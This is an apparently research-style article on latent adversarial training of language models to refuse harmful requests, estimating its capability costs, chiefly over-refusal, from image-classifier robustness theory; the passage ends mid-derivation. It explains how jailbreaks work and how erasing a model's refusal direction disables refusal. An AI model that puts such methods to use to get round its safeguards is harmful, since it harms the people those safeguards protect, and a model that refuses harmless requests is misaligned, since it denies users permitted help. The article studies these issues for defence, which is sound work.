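# Predicting the capability costs of latent-space adversarial training from vision robustness theory

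## What is trained, and what it can cost

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a language model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. During training, an optimisation procedure alters the numbers that the model computes between its input and its output, pushing it towards compliance. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights until it refuses anyway. Researchers took the idea from adversarial training of image classifiers, which defends against pictures subtly altered to cause a wrong label. Classifiers trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and a body of theory explains why. Anyone planning to apply LAT to a language model would want to estimate the corresponding loss of capability before paying for the training run, and the image theory is the obvious place to look for an estimate.

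According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), adversarial training in the broad sense is almost ubiquitous for state-of-the-art models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it a standard but flawed defence, and lists LAT and a closely related method among the attempts to improve it.

### Adversarial training of an image classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values x of a picture and outputs a label y. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to keep a loss L(θ, x, y) small on average, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A network trained this way can be very accurate and still fail when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated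 the defence as a game with two steps. First an adversary, which is a piece of optimisation code, looks for the alteration δ that raises the loss most. Then the trainer updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. In symbols:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part of the formula, the adversary maximises the loss on each picture over all alterations no larger than ε, the perturbation radius. In the outer part, the trainer minimises the average of these worst cases over the data 𝒟. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. Work on language models mostly uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which lets the adversary concentrate the change in a few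 numbers or spread it thinly over many.

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it by projected gradient descent. The procedure starts at a random point within the radius. It computes how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the loss, then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed region, a projection moves the picture back to the nearest allowed point. After repeating this process, the trainer uses the altered picture, with its correct label, as an ordinary training example. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255.

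Mądry and colleagues tested how good the approximation is by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conceded that a much worse alteration could still exist in some isolated spot, but gradient-based searches are unlikely to find it.

Their large CIFAR-10 network reached a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) of 95.2% when trained on natural pictures and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, the share of pictures it labelled correctly when an adversary could alter each one within the radius, was 45.8% against their strongest attack. On handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.8%. Networks that were too small for adversarial training ended up assigning the same class to every picture.

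Later work has not eliminated the loss of clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers from 2018 to 2024 with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The mean shortfall in clean accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of alteration. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8, the shortfall among exact architecture matches was 7.9 points, which happens to equal the gap Mądry and colleagues found in 2017. Only two adversarially trained models were more accurate than their ordinarily trained matches, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel did not match training data or recipes, so these estimates of the effect of adversarial training may also reflect those differences.

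### Transformers, refusal and jailbreaks

A language model's structure determines where an adversary can act. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a series of additions. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between token positions, a second component processes each position separately, and both add their results to the existing vectors. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and it is a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. The vectors a model computes along the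 way are all called activations.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change made at layer 8 reaches every later layer unless a layer in between removes it.

Developers fine-tune chat models to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. The simplest way to teach a model to decline is refusal training, which is ordinary fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, with no adversary. It works well on requests that resemble the training examples. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer despite this training, for instance by wrapping the request in a story or appending text found by a search algorithm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, one large competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production systems.

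Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks interfere with a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models, defined as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Erasing that direction from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing. Adding it made them refuse even harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga.

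### Moving the adversary inside the model

LAT keeps the two-step game and changes the place where the adversary acts. Cut the model at some layer into an early part f, which turns the text x into activations, and a late part g, which turns activations into an answer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as:

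$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

In this formula, δ is outside f, whereas in the image formula it is inside. The trainer wants the answer $y_i$, and the adversary chooses δ to make that answer as unlikely as possible. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it doesn't aim for any particular wrong answer.

Casper and colleagues hypothesized that many failures are hard to trigger by searching over text but easier to trigger by altering a model's activations. They did not expect real attackers to alter activations, but thought that training against these alterations would protect against prompts nobody had thought of. Some altered activations correspond to no possible text, however, and training may sacrifice capabilities to protect against them. To limit this, they clipped altered activations to the range found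 in unaltered ones.

In a targeted attack the adversary has a destination. It receives a specific harmful answer $\tilde{y}_i$ and searches for the alteration that makes that answer likely:

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\; \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The trainer then updates the weights so that the model refuses with $\delta_i^{*}$ in place. This is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because the adversary minimises one loss and the trainer another. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to one by giving each side two loss terms. Its adversary raises the probability of the harmful answer and lowers that of the refusal, while its trainer does the reverse. Neither loss is exactly the negative of the other, so theorems about the value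 of a min-max game apply to targeted LAT only approximately.

Several details of their set-up are relevant to capability loss. The adversary alters activations only at the positions of the prompt, not the answer, because adversary and trainer use different answers to the same prompt. It acts on the residual stream at several layers, which Sheshadri and colleagues found usually worked better than a single layer. They settled on four roughly evenly spaced layers, which were 8, 16, 24 and 30 in the jailbreak experiments on Llama2-7B. Each layer has its own L2 limit, so a quoted radius is the limit for one layer, not for the total disturbance. Each later layer's alteration comes on top of the effects of earlier ones. They chose the radius by trying a range of values, a search that a good prediction would shorten.

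A model trained only on harmful requests can satisfy the objective by refusing everything, much as the undersized image networks gave every picture the same label when faced with a strong adversary. The designers of R2D2, an earlier defence that trained on automatically generated attack text, ran into this problem and added benign data, which consists of harmless requests with good answers. Sheshadri and colleagues also add a loss on benign data, either ordinary training on good answers or a penalty for drifting from the original model. They always compute this loss with no adversary present. Altering only the harmful requests is called one-sided perturbation. It has no counterpart in the image objective above, where the adversary may alter every picture.

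If f is only the token embedding and g contains every layer of the network, LAT becomes embedding-space adversarial training, also called continuous adversarial training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) alter the embedding of each prompt token separately, within a radius of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size of the model's embeddings, depending on the model. They run ten steps of search. This is faster than searching over prompts because a vector can move by any small amount along a gradient, whereas text changes in whole tokens, so a search has to try combinations. Xhonneux and colleagues put the compute needed for R2D2's training at 299 times that of their own. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) divides the objective in the same way, into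 an adversarial loss that teaches harmless responses under attack and a utility loss that preserves the model's usefulness.

### How the method developed

Adversarial training of hidden layers began with image models, and its first aim was better accuracy. *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2017) perturbed the activations of intermediate layers to reduce overfitting, and this raised clean accuracy. In a small trial on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 43.3%, compared with 40.5% when the input was perturbed instead. These gains are only weak evidence against the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because the adversary was weak. To save computation, it reused gradients from the previous batch and did not search for the worst case.

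Two years later, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) introduced the name "latent adversarial training" in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They noticed that classifiers which resisted altered pictures were still easy to fool through their hidden layers, so they trained such classifiers for a few more rounds against two adversaries, one at the input and one at a hidden layer. They scaled the hidden-layer radius to the distance by which adversarial pictures moved that layer's activations, a sensible way to define a "small" change in values that can't be judged by eye. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than after the same amount of further input-only training (87.80% versus 87.27%), but on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, it was lower (89.86% versus 91.83%).

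The CIFAR-10 gain is relative to adversarial training. The network scored 95.01% when trained without an adversary. Adversarial training lowered that by nearly eight points, and LAT recovered about half a point of the loss.

*Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) extended the min-max objective to alterations at several hidden layers at once. Casper and colleagues then applied the method to language models of up to 7 billion parameters, using untargeted attacks on the residual stream to protect against unforeseen failures, such as backdoors activated by a hidden trigger in the text. In their image experiments, LAT gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than input-space training, and the baseline was again another form of adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues published targeted versions in the same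 year to defend against jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues' strongest model combined an adversary at the embeddings with others in the layers above.

Most variants since then differ in how they construct the alteration. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, divide earlier methods into those that aim at a fixed harmful answer and those that remove the refusal direction. They argue that both kinds expose the model to too narrow a range of misbehaviour. Their adversary instead learns a set of alterations at a shallow layer that cause large and mutually different shifts at a deeper one, without aiming at a harmful answer. They apply the alterations to harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and on the harmless requests they penalise any change in the model's answers. A prediction made for the method of Sheshadri and colleagues would therefore not automatically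 hold for theirs, although both are called LAT.

### Three capability costs

For an image classifier, the price of robustness is a single number, the drop in clean accuracy. A chat model can get worse in several ways. Capability cost means the loss that the adversarial part of training causes in any of three things: answering harmless requests, knowledge, and quality of answers. For each of these, with S as the score on a suitable test,

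$$\text{cost} = S(\text{refusal training}) - S(\text{the same training with an adversary})$$

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about the effect of adversarial training. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, Llama2-7B-chat complied with 97.6% of harmless requests before further training, 93.6% after refusal training alone, and 96.2% after refusal training with adversaries. Compared with refusal training alone, adding adversaries did not reduce compliance and may have raised it, though the standard errors are wide enough to leave the gain in doubt.

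One possible cost is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests. To detect it, Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones and counted the replies that contained stock refusal phrases. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 such requests and checked the replies by hand. Both groups tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. For answer quality, which is harder to measure, both used MT-Bench, which scores open-ended replies, while Chen and colleagues report how often a model's answers win on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test.

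A model can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had tested safety with the model's chat formatting switched on and usefulness with it switched off. When they switched it on for ordinary questions too, R2D2 often refused harmless requests, which the earlier usefulness scores had not shown. To be checkable, a forecast of capability loss must therefore specify the score, the baseline and the radius.

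Of the three costs, over-refusal most resembles lost clean accuracy, because deciding whether to refuse is a classification task in which harmless requests correspond to unaltered images. Knowledge and answer quality have no such direct counterpart, because the adversary never attacks them. If they decline, it is a side effect of changing weights that the model also uses for everything else. Whether the image results can be used to predict these three costs depends first on how far refusal training meets the conditions under which those results hold.

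## Check whether the assumptions of the image results hold for refusal training

A theorem about robust image classifiers holds for refusal training only as far as its assumptions do. Most of the image theory assumes that the adversary may alter examples of every class, that no alteration changes the right label, and that any lost accuracy is on the task the network is learning. LAT departs from all three assumptions, and some departures make a prediction from image theory too low while others make it too high, so it helps to examine each one before calculating anything.

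| | Image theory | LAT for refusal | What this does to a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked examples | All classes | Usually harmful requests only | Over-refusal can rise where the theory predicts no loss |
| What the adversary alters | Pixels, on a fixed scale | Activations, whose scale can change during training | A fixed radius can become relatively smaller |
| Norm | Often ℓ∞, sometimes L2 | L2, with a separate limit for each layer | Constants need converting |
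| Right answer after the alteration | Assumed to stay the same | Doubtful at a large radius | Some over-refusal may be unavoidable |
| Accuracy at stake | Same task as in training | Same task for over-refusal, other tasks for knowledge and answer quality | The formulas cover over-refusal only |
| Starting point | A learner that knows only the training examples | A chat model that already refuses | Required numbers of examples do not carry over |
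| Adversary after training | Same kind as in training | Someone writing text | Robust accuracy in a formula is not the attack success rate |

A limit in one norm can be converted to another, but the conversion factor can be large. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves its results for two equally common classes and the ℓ∞ norm, and leaves other norms to later work. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the adversary change all d coordinates by ε at once, for an L2 length of ε√d. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a change of 0.01 in each has an L2 length of 0.64. If each token has its own limit, as in the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, the total L2 change across a 100-token prompt can be ten times the quoted radius.

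A robustness theorem compares scores on a single distribution of examples. Even for over-refusal, it applies only if the harmless requests in the test resemble those in training. It doesn't apply to MMLU scores, because MMLU measures performance on a different task from refusal training.

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to a learner with no information about the two classes beyond its training examples. A chat model already has a refusal direction, and Llama2-7B-chat refused every plain harmful request in the tests of Sheshadri and colleagues before they trained it further. It should therefore need fewer examples than the bound implies. But pretraining also gives a chat model many other abilities to lose, which a network starting from random weights doesn't have.

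Real attackers write text, so robustness to altered activations has to carry over to altered prompts. Some evidence suggests that it does. Across several versions of the small model Gemma, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, an attack that searches over text. They measured this for altered embeddings, so it may not hold for changes to deeper layers.

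### When the adversary attacks only one class

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest image result on class balance. It derives the best possible robust classifier for two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), when the adversary may shift examples of both. If the classes are equally common, the best robust classifier is also the best ordinary one, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. If one class is more common, the two classifiers differ, regardless of the model or the amount of data. LAT does not meet the condition that the adversary may shift both classes, and a one-dimensional example is enough to show what effect this has.

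Suppose the model places each request at a point on a line, such as its position along the refusal direction. Harmful requests follow N(2,1), a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, and harmless ones follow N(−2,1). The model refuses whenever the position exceeds a threshold t. The adversary can move a harmful request by 1 towards the harmless side but cannot move harmless requests.

Dobriban and colleagues use a step in their proof that also works here. Shifting every example by 1 towards the threshold produces the same errors as leaving the examples alone and moving the mean of their distribution by 1. Attacked harmful requests therefore behave like draws from N(1,1). With Φ(z) for the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z, the two error rates are

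$$\text{over-refusal} = 1-\Phi(t+2), \qquad \text{missed attacks} = \Phi(t-1).$$

Without an adversary, and with both kinds of request weighted equally, the best threshold is 0, halfway between the means, and over-refusal is 2.3%. This model misses 15.9% of attacks. Training against the adversary moves the best threshold to −0.5, halfway between 1 and −2. Missed attacks then fall and over-refusal rises, both to 6.7%.

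Refusals of harmless requests nearly triple, but average clean accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 96.3% because the lower threshold also catches more of the unattacked harmful requests.

If the adversary could also move harmless requests by 1, those requests would behave like draws from N(−1,1). The midpoint would return to 0, and clean accuracy would not change. Over-refusal therefore rises only because the adversary can move only harmful requests.

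A trainer can oppose the shift by giving harmless requests more weight. Let each harmless request count w times as much as a harmful one. At the best threshold, a tiny move in either direction must gain as much on one class as it loses on the other, which means that the weighted heights of the two curves are equal there. For a shift of size s, with s below 4, this gives

$$t = -\frac{s}{2} + \frac{\ln w}{4-s}.$$

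Setting s = 0 gives the threshold for ordinary refusal training with the same weights, which is the right baseline for measuring the drop in capability. The table below uses s = 1 for adversarial training. In every column, it counts the attacks missed when the shift is 1.

| Weight of harmless requests, w | Over-refusal, no adversary in training | Over-refusal, adversary in training | Missed attacks, no adversary in training | Missed attacks, adversary in training |
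|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4.9% | 15.0% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 25.7% | 15.0% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 30.4% | 19.7% |

The capability loss shrinks from about ten percentage points in the top row to about one in the bottom row, but much of the protection is lost too. At a weight of about 4.5, the adversarially trained threshold returns to 0, and the error rates are exactly those of equal-weight training without an adversary.

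The two-sided formula from the image result can wrongly predict that over-refusal will fall. With a typical data mix (w = 7) and both classes under attack, the best threshold moves from 0.49 to 0.97, away from the harmless majority, and over-refusal falls from 0.6% to about 0.15%. Over-refusal rises with the same mix in the one-sided case.

The weight w depends on more than the ratio of benign to harmful examples in the training set. Xhonneux and colleagues trained on seven benign examples for every harmful one. R2D2, an older defence, used the same ratio, with 224 benign and 32 harmful examples in each batch, but the resulting model answered only 42.5% of the harmless test requests. General chat data is mostly far from the threshold between answering and refusing, so it does little to keep that threshold from moving. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request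 when it began with "Could you please". Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this to the harmful training requests, most of which were blunt commands. A few harmless commands in the benign data might have done more to prevent such refusals than thousands of ordinary conversations.

### The model that refuses everything

A model that refuses every request is perfectly robust under one-sided attack, at any radius. In the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, such a model would score poorly. They point out that a classifier with one fixed answer is perfectly robust on only one of two classes, so its robust accuracy is one half. Under one-sided attack, only the benign data can prevent training from producing a model that always refuses.

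In the one-dimensional example, the model refuses half of all harmless requests once the threshold reaches −2. Without an adversary, this happens only when a harmless request counts about 1/3,000 as much as a harmful one. With an adversarial shift of 1, it happens at 1/90. A trainer with any reasonable amount of benign data still stays well above that weight at this radius.

But once the radius allows a shift of 4, the attacked harmful requests have the same distribution as the harmless ones, so no threshold separates them. From that radius up, the best policy is to refuse everything if w is below 1 and answer everything if w is above 1. If the adversary can shift both classes, this happens at a shift of 2.

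*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same danger in a related method, which trains a model to keep refusing after the trainer removes its known refusal directions. One shortcut the paper describes is refusing all queries. Its benign data include XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, so at least some of the examples lie near the border between harmless and harmful. The base model wrote the answers used for training.

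CAPO, a variant by Xhonneux and colleagues, does not need benign data. It compares the trained model's odds of refusing rather than giving a harmful answer, under attack, with the original model's odds without an attack. The loss is smallest when the natural logarithm of the ratio between these odds equals a target of 1/(2β), where β is a setting. For β = 0.25 the target is 2, so the odds should grow about 7.4-fold. Further growth raises the loss again, so the objective no longer rewards an unlimited push towards refusal. The original model replaces the benign data, and a prediction has to treat it as part of the weight w.

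### Earlier work on one-sided attacks

Spam filtering has the same asymmetry, since nobody disguises an ordinary email as spam. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) cites a game-theoretic spam filter from 2004 as an early example of cost-sensitive training against an adversary. The paper's method lets the trainer specify in a table how much harm is done when an adversary turns one class into another. The objective adds an ordinary loss on all unaltered pictures to a robustness loss on the harmful changes only, which is close to the structure of LAT with benign data.

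On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 2 on the 0–255 scale, a network defended against every change of class misclassified 31.80% of unaltered pictures. Networks that Zhang and Evans defended only against selected changes misclassified between 24.80% and 31.55%, and were also more robust to those changes. On handwritten digits, the differences in clean error were small and went in both directions. Defending against fewer changes can therefore reduce clean error, at least compared with defending against all of them. The baseline was itself a robust network, so the comparison doesn't show that selective defence keeps clean error as low as it would be with no defence. Zhang and Evans also report error averaged over all classes, which can hide a loss concentrated in the undefended ones, as it did in the one-dimensional example.

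Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, study classifiers with a "sensitive" class, such as malware, whose predictions must withstand altered inputs, and a second class that nobody attacks. A single number τ shifts the threshold between the two. As τ grows, the guaranteed radius for the sensitive class grows without limit, and accuracy on the other class falls to zero. The equivalent in refusal training is a model that refuses everything. To compare methods fairly, Pfrommer and colleagues set τ so that clean accuracy is the same on both classes before measuring robustness. Comparisons of LAT models could similarly match over-refusal first, so that a model doesn't look more robust merely because it refuses more often.

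### Activations that grow

Pixel values have a fixed range, so a radius of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is the same fraction of that range throughout training. Activations have no fixed range, and the LAT objective includes the weights θ of both the early part of the model, f, and the late part, g. Unless the trainer freezes the layers before the attacked one, those layers can learn to produce larger activations. A fixed radius then becomes smaller relative to the activations. For example, a radius of 1 is 10% of an activation vector with a norm of 10, but 5% of one with a norm of 20.

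*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) points out that a model could make perturbations to its word embeddings insignificant by learning embeddings with a very large norm. To prevent this, the paper normalises the embeddings before perturbing them. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) does the same, giving every entry mean 0 and variance 1, and also normalises the baseline model's embeddings for a fair comparison.

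Rescaling reduces both the predicted over-refusal and the protection. Suppose that the early layers double every position in the one-dimensional example, so that the means are ±4 and the standard deviation is 2, while the adversary in training still moves requests by 1. The best equal-weight threshold is still −0.5 in the new units. Over-refusal falls from 6.7% to 4.0%, and the model misses 4.0% of the training adversary's attacks. But a jailbreak changes the text before it reaches the early layers, so they double its shift to 2, and the model misses 10.6% of these attacks.

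Normalisation layers don't stop a model from escaping the alterations by enlarging its activations, and can make this easier. Most current transformers divide the residual stream by its own size before passing it to each component, but LAT usually alters the stream before that division. The division keeps the angle of the altered vector and discards its size. An alteration of size 1 at right angles to the activation vector turns it by 5.7 degrees if the vector has a norm of 10, but by only 2.9 degrees if the norm is 20. Without an alteration, the next component receives the same input whether or not the vector has been enlarged. Enlarging the stream still has a small drawback, because each later layer adds its output to the stream, and that output must grow too or it will have less effect.

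The loss on benign data does little to stop activations from growing, since it depends on the model's answers and not on the size of its activations. Freezing the earlier layers would solve the problem, as would setting the radius as a fraction of the current norm. Xhonneux and colleagues trained only additions to the linear layers, which leaves the embedding table fixed, so their radius stays the same relative to the embeddings. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that allows for the different spread of each activation and found no clear difference in results. That is mildly reassuring about unequal scales within a layer, but it is little evidence about growth during training. Fine-tuning runs are short, so the growth may well be small. Anyone with access to the model can check by comparing average norms at the attacked layer before and after training.

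### Alterations that change the right answer

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer before and after an alteration, which makes sense only if that answer is still right. This assumption can fail even for images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest alteration that changes the true label of the picture x. A classifier that is robust beyond ε*(x) must mislabel some pictures, because it gives the old label to pictures that now show something else.

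Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer on 87% of test pictures when each pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit and asked people to label them. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the digits that a program had altered and on 12% of those altered by hand. These errors occurred because the guarantee held, so the classifier kept its original answer even when the changes made people see a different digit.

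The corresponding failure in LAT is over-refusal. If a harmful request and a harmless one produce activations less than ε apart at the attacked layer, the adversary can turn the first set of activations into exactly the second. The later layers then receive the same input in both cases, so the model cannot refuse one request and answer the other. If training succeeds on the altered harmful request, the model must also start its reply to the harmless one with a refusal. A smaller radius removes this conflict, but more data or longer training does not.

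The argument is exact for the first token of the answer, which the model computes from the prompt positions alone. Later answer tokens can still get some information about the original request from the layers before the attacked one, where the prompt is unaltered. If the adversary attacks the embeddings instead, every layer receives the altered prompt, so later tokens can't get this information.

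The length of the refusal direction gives a rough scale for judging when a radius is too large. An adversary with a radius of that length can move the average harmful activation onto the average harmless one. Turning one particular request into another usually takes a longer move, because requests also differ in topic and wording. A shorter move may be enough to remove only what marks a request as harmful while leaving its topic readable. It is hard to say whether refusal is still the right answer after such a change, because nobody can read an altered activation vector the way people can look at an altered digit and name it.

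A better measure of distance would not fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that is always consistent with the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task. For refusal, anyone who could construct such a measure would already have a perfect test of which requests are harmful.

### What to record before predicting

- **Attacked requests.** Note whether the adversary alters harmful requests only. If it also alters harmless ones, as in the method of Chen and colleagues, the one-sided formula doesn't apply.
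- **Place of attack.** List the layers and the token positions.
- **Radius.** Give the norm, and state whether the limit applies to each token, each layer or the whole prompt.
- **Scale.** Measure the average activation norm at every attacked layer before training, and again at checkpoints. Express the radius as a fraction of it.
- **Escape routes.** Record which earlier layers are trainable and whether normalisation comes before or after the alteration.
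- **Separation.** Measure the length of the refusal direction at each attacked layer and the spread of harmful and harmless requests along it. These replace the 4 and the 1 in the worked example.
- **Nearest neighbours.** Find the smallest distances between activations of harmful and harmless requests, and compare them with the radius.
- **Benign data.** Record the number of examples, their weight in the loss and the share that resembles harmful requests in style or topic. Include any penalty for drifting from the original model.
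- **Starting model.** Measure its over-refusal and its refusal of plain harmful requests before training.
- **Target of the prediction.** Name the score, the test set, the chat formatting and the baseline run without an adversary, with the same data and weights.

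## Find out whether a loss would remain with unlimited data

More training examples can recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but not all of it if the best possible robust classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs than the best ordinary one. This permanent loss is the difference in clean error (100% minus clean accuracy) between two classifiers designed with full knowledge of how requests are distributed. The ordinary classifier minimises clean error, and the robust classifier minimises robust error (100% minus robust accuracy). If the permanent loss makes up most of a forecast, collecting more of the same requests won't help much, and the trainer has to change the radius, the attacked layer or the weighting of the data.

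Image researchers have proved that a loss would remain with unlimited data under some assumptions and that none would remain under others. They disagree about which assumptions real data meet.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a simple artificial distribution, robustness requires a loss of accuracy that remains even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of the weak features has variance 1/d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, this average has the same sign as the label 99.87% of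 the time. If p is 0.95, an ordinary classifier is therefore more accurate when it relies on the weak features than on the strong one.

Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. It can shift each weak feature against the label, moving the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature can only move from 1 to 0.94, so its sign stays the same.

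To see what this does to any classifier, let A be its error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is right, and B its error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is wrong. Then

$$\text{clean error} = pA + (1-p)B.$$

Take an example whose strong feature is right and reverse its weak features. It now looks like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier mislabels a share B of those, and the label it wrongly gives them is the correct one here. So it labels a share B of these altered examples correctly. By the same argument, it labels correctly a share A of the altered examples whose strong feature is wrong. Other alterations may do even more damage, so

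$$\text{robust accuracy} \le pB + (1-p)A.$$

Suppose clean accuracy is at least 1−δ, which leaves an error budget of δ. Each unit of B uses up 1−p of the budget and adds p to the limit on robust accuracy. Each unit of A uses up p and adds only 1−p. Since p is at least one half, the limit is highest when the whole budget goes to B. That means A = 0 and B = δ/(1−p), which gives the theorem:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

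For p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. The derivation does not depend on the number of training examples.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained image networks on training sets of different sizes. Adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full training sets. A permanent loss would produce this pattern, although a full image dataset is far from unlimited data.

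The theorem assumes an ℓ∞ limit, and its argument is much less useful under the L2 limit used in LAT. Shifting 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each takes a perturbation of L2 length 6, while turning the strong feature from +1 into −1 takes a length of only 2. An L2 adversary that can reverse the weak features can therefore also reverse the strong one, so no feature in the example is robust to it.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, compare two problems with Gaussian classes that are equally easy without an adversary. In one, the difference between the classes is spread evenly over all d coordinates, and in the other it lies in a single coordinate. Against a suitable ℓ∞ adversary, no classifier does better than guessing on the first problem, but a nearly perfect robust classifier exists for the second. Against an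 L2 adversary, the two problems are equally hard, because one is a rotation of the other. Spreading a signal over many coordinates therefore doesn't make it fragile under an L2 limit, so we need a different account of which features are fragile under LAT.

### The best robust direction under an L2 limit

Suppose that activations for harmful requests are drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ, and those for harmless requests from a Gaussian with mean −μ. Both Gaussians have covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely each feature varies and which features vary together. The two classes are equally common, and the adversary can change activations from either class within an L2 radius ε smaller than the length of μ. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) found the best robust classifier for this problem in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Dan and colleagues simplified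 the result.

The adversary's best strategy is to shift every harmful request by the same vector −z and every harmless one by +z. It chooses z to make the shifted means as hard to distinguish as possible, given the spread of the data:

$$\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\;(\mu-z)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z).$$

After the shift, the trainer faces an ordinary classification problem with means μ−z and −(μ−z). Its best direction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ−z). At the minimum, z must point along w, since otherwise the adversary could do better by rotating it. Writing z = τw and solving for w gives the form that Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses:

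$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \tau\,\|w\|=\varepsilon.$$

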